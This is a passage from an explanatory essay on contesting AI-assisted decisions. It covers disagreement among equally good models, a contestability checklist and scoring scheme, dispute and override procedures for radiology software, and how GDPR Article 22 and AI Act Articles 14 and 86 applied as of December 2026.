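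The remaining ground is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices during training, so they could easily have ended up with a different model of the same quality. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever decision is correct:

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \ge \min(\text{share approving},\ \text{share refusing})$$

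This is weaker evidence than the other two kinds. Before anyone knows its decision, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. But if refusal is correct, the 30 models that would approve her are the mistaken ones, and the bank isn't using any of those. The split shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review the refusal but doesn't prove it was wrong.

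### A checklist for contestable systems

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, drew on 92 papers to compile more than twenty criteria for contestable AI. These include letting people challenge the data as well as the final output, and ensuring that a successful challenge can change the outcome. Organisations should also name who handles challenges, offer a route to a higher authority, keep secure records and publish how often challenges succeed. They should protect people from retaliation and let staff override high-stakes systems immediately.

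Moreira and colleagues convert eight properties of a system into a score between 0 and 1. One of their examples is hospital software that labels chest X-rays as "disease" or "no disease" and adds a heatmap.

| Property | Maximum | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Quality of records | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 |
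| Response to feedback | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Users' rating of explanations | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 |

The software gets 0.15 for having a heatmap, whether or not the heatmap helps anyone notice an error. A perfect process for handling disputes would earn at most 0.07 under "ease of contesting". Experiments on heatmaps give little reason to give them so much weight, though the weights reflect the view that contesting an output depends on having it explained. In this example, clinicians couldn't override the software in real time, only IT staff could see its records, and the hospital didn't systematically use disputes to improve the model. Those obstacles would probably matter more than the heatmap to a radiographer with a correct objection.

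The criteria are useful as a checklist, but the score is not yet a reliable measurement. The researchers rated unnamed systems themselves and describe no experiment testing whether people challenge more errors when a system scores higher. They also report a total score of 0.44 for a loan system, although its component scores add up to 0.51.

### Disputes, records and reasons

A hospital could give the radiographer a dispute button that sends the X-ray to a second reader, since sending feedback only to the developer would not help the patient. In the earlier example of 200 outputs marked 90%, she disagrees with 44, and the software is right in 27 of those disputes. If the second reader settled nine in ten disputes correctly, about 40 of those 44 patients would get the right diagnosis, compared with 27 if the radiographer always accepted the software's answer. The second reader should look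 at the X-ray before seeing the score or heatmap, because the same display could sway both readers.

The hospital could also log each override and how it turned out. To learn how many correct readings staff abandon, it would have to record their first judgements and check a sample of outputs that nobody disputed.

Such a log could be unfair to good staff. The radiographer in the example is wrong in 27 of her 44 disputes, so a manager who looked only at her failed objections might think she was a poor reader. But she spotted 17 of the software's 20 errors. If staff expect managers to use the log this way, they will stop objecting.

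This is one reason to protect staff who overrule the AI on reasonable grounds and turn out to be wrong. Another, in line with Porter's argument about officials, is that a radiographer who wrongly accepts an output can blame the software. Unless the hospital treats that mistake the same as wrongly overruling the software, agreeing is safer for her even when she has good reason to disagree.

Software can also make accepting an output easier than rejecting it. If staff can accept with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject, some will accept to save time. Requiring reasons for both would remove this imbalance but add writing to every case. Staff would write less if they had to give a reason only when the output differs from their recorded first reading, whether they then keep that reading or drop it.

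The evidence on all these measures is limited. Moreira and colleagues don't test them, and participants in the main experiments on scores and heatmaps had no reviewer to appeal to. Those experiments also didn't vary who had to give reasons or who risked blame for overruling the AI.

### Rights under EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an exception allows such a decision, for example with the person's explicit consent, she can normally demand human intervention, put forward her point of view and contest the decision. Other articles give her the right to see the data an organisation holds about her and to have mistakes corrected.

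Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This excludes many of the situations in which scores and heatmaps matter, because a radiographer or a police officer makes the final decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by employing someone who simply follows the score.

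In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of a woman who couldn't get a ten-euro-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must describe to her "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), and handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to test alternative data and learn how far equally good models disagree. Article 22 doesn't mention either right, so this is an interpretation of it.

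The EU AI Act deals more directly with overreliance. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and override it. It also names automation bias and requires providers to enable those people to remain aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the same resemblance could mislead both. National or EU law can waive this check for police where it considers the check disproportionate.

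Knowing about automation bias may not help people much. In Li's experiment with city photographs, people who learned that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn a radiographer about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many X-rays she reads in an hour and who hears her objections. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support, but this doesn't amount to a duty to review the overseers' objections.

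Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation when they suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't provide for a review, so they still need the GDPR or another law to contest the decision.

None of these three articles specifies the form of a confidence score or heatmap. They don't require a percentage to be calibrated on local cases, or a heatmap to fade when the evidence is weak. Article 14 refers only to "interpretation tools and methods", so a provider could cite a heatmap as such a tool without showing that it helps users catch errors. Technical standards could add more detailed rules, but most were still unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).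 The Parliament has since updated that timeline.

### What applies in December 2026

Partly because those standards were delayed, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Main examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated loan refusals | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
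| AI Act, Article 14, for products covered by Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86, for most uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring | Probably 2 August 2026 |

So no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The date for Article 86 is less certain. It is in the Act's section on remedies, and the law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, people can already use Article 86. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027, so a bank might argue that the right has no effect before then.

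The July amendments also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. This could matter particularly for heatmaps, which Jabbour's participants may have lacked the training to use.

### Rights that depend on doubt

A common-sense objection to all these procedures is that nobody will use them if the display has already persuaded people that the output is right. The strength of this objection depends on how many correct readings people abandon. The share of the AI's errors that a dispute procedure corrects is

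$$C = q\,(1 - s)\,d\,r$$

where q is the share of errors for which the user's first reading is correct, s is the share of those readings she gives up, d is the share of her remaining objections that she submits, and r is the share of those that a reviewer upholds. The table assumes that q is 85% and r is 90%.

| Correct readings given up | Errors corrected if she submits 40% of objections | If she submits 80% |
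|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 15% | 31% |
| 25% | 23% | 46% |

Even a good procedure corrects almost no errors if users give up nearly every correct reading, but the experiments that recorded first answers found less switching than that. People in Chen's diabetes experiment gave up 46% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, which is close to the middle row. At that rate, making it easier and safer to object would correct more errors than halving the share of correct readings that people abandon, and doing both would correct the most. The calculation assumes that users form a judgement before they see the output, which is another reason to record that judgement first.

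The objection has less force when the person affected has information the software lacks. The loan applicant knows the debt isn't hers, whatever percentage the bank sees, and Jason Killinger knew who he was when the casino's software identified him as someone else. People like them need a procedure that requires someone to check their evidence before acting on the output, because a lawsuit like Alain Vizcay Osorio's can go ahead only after the harm is done.

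A patient sent home with a missed wrist fracture may not know that it was missed or that software examined her X-ray. Even if she asks for an explanation, Article 86 of the EU AI Act is unlikely to help her. The article covers only uses listed in Annex III, and fracture-detection software normally counts as high-risk as a medical device under Annex I. Her best protection is still a radiographer who notices the fracture and has a way to object to the software's output.
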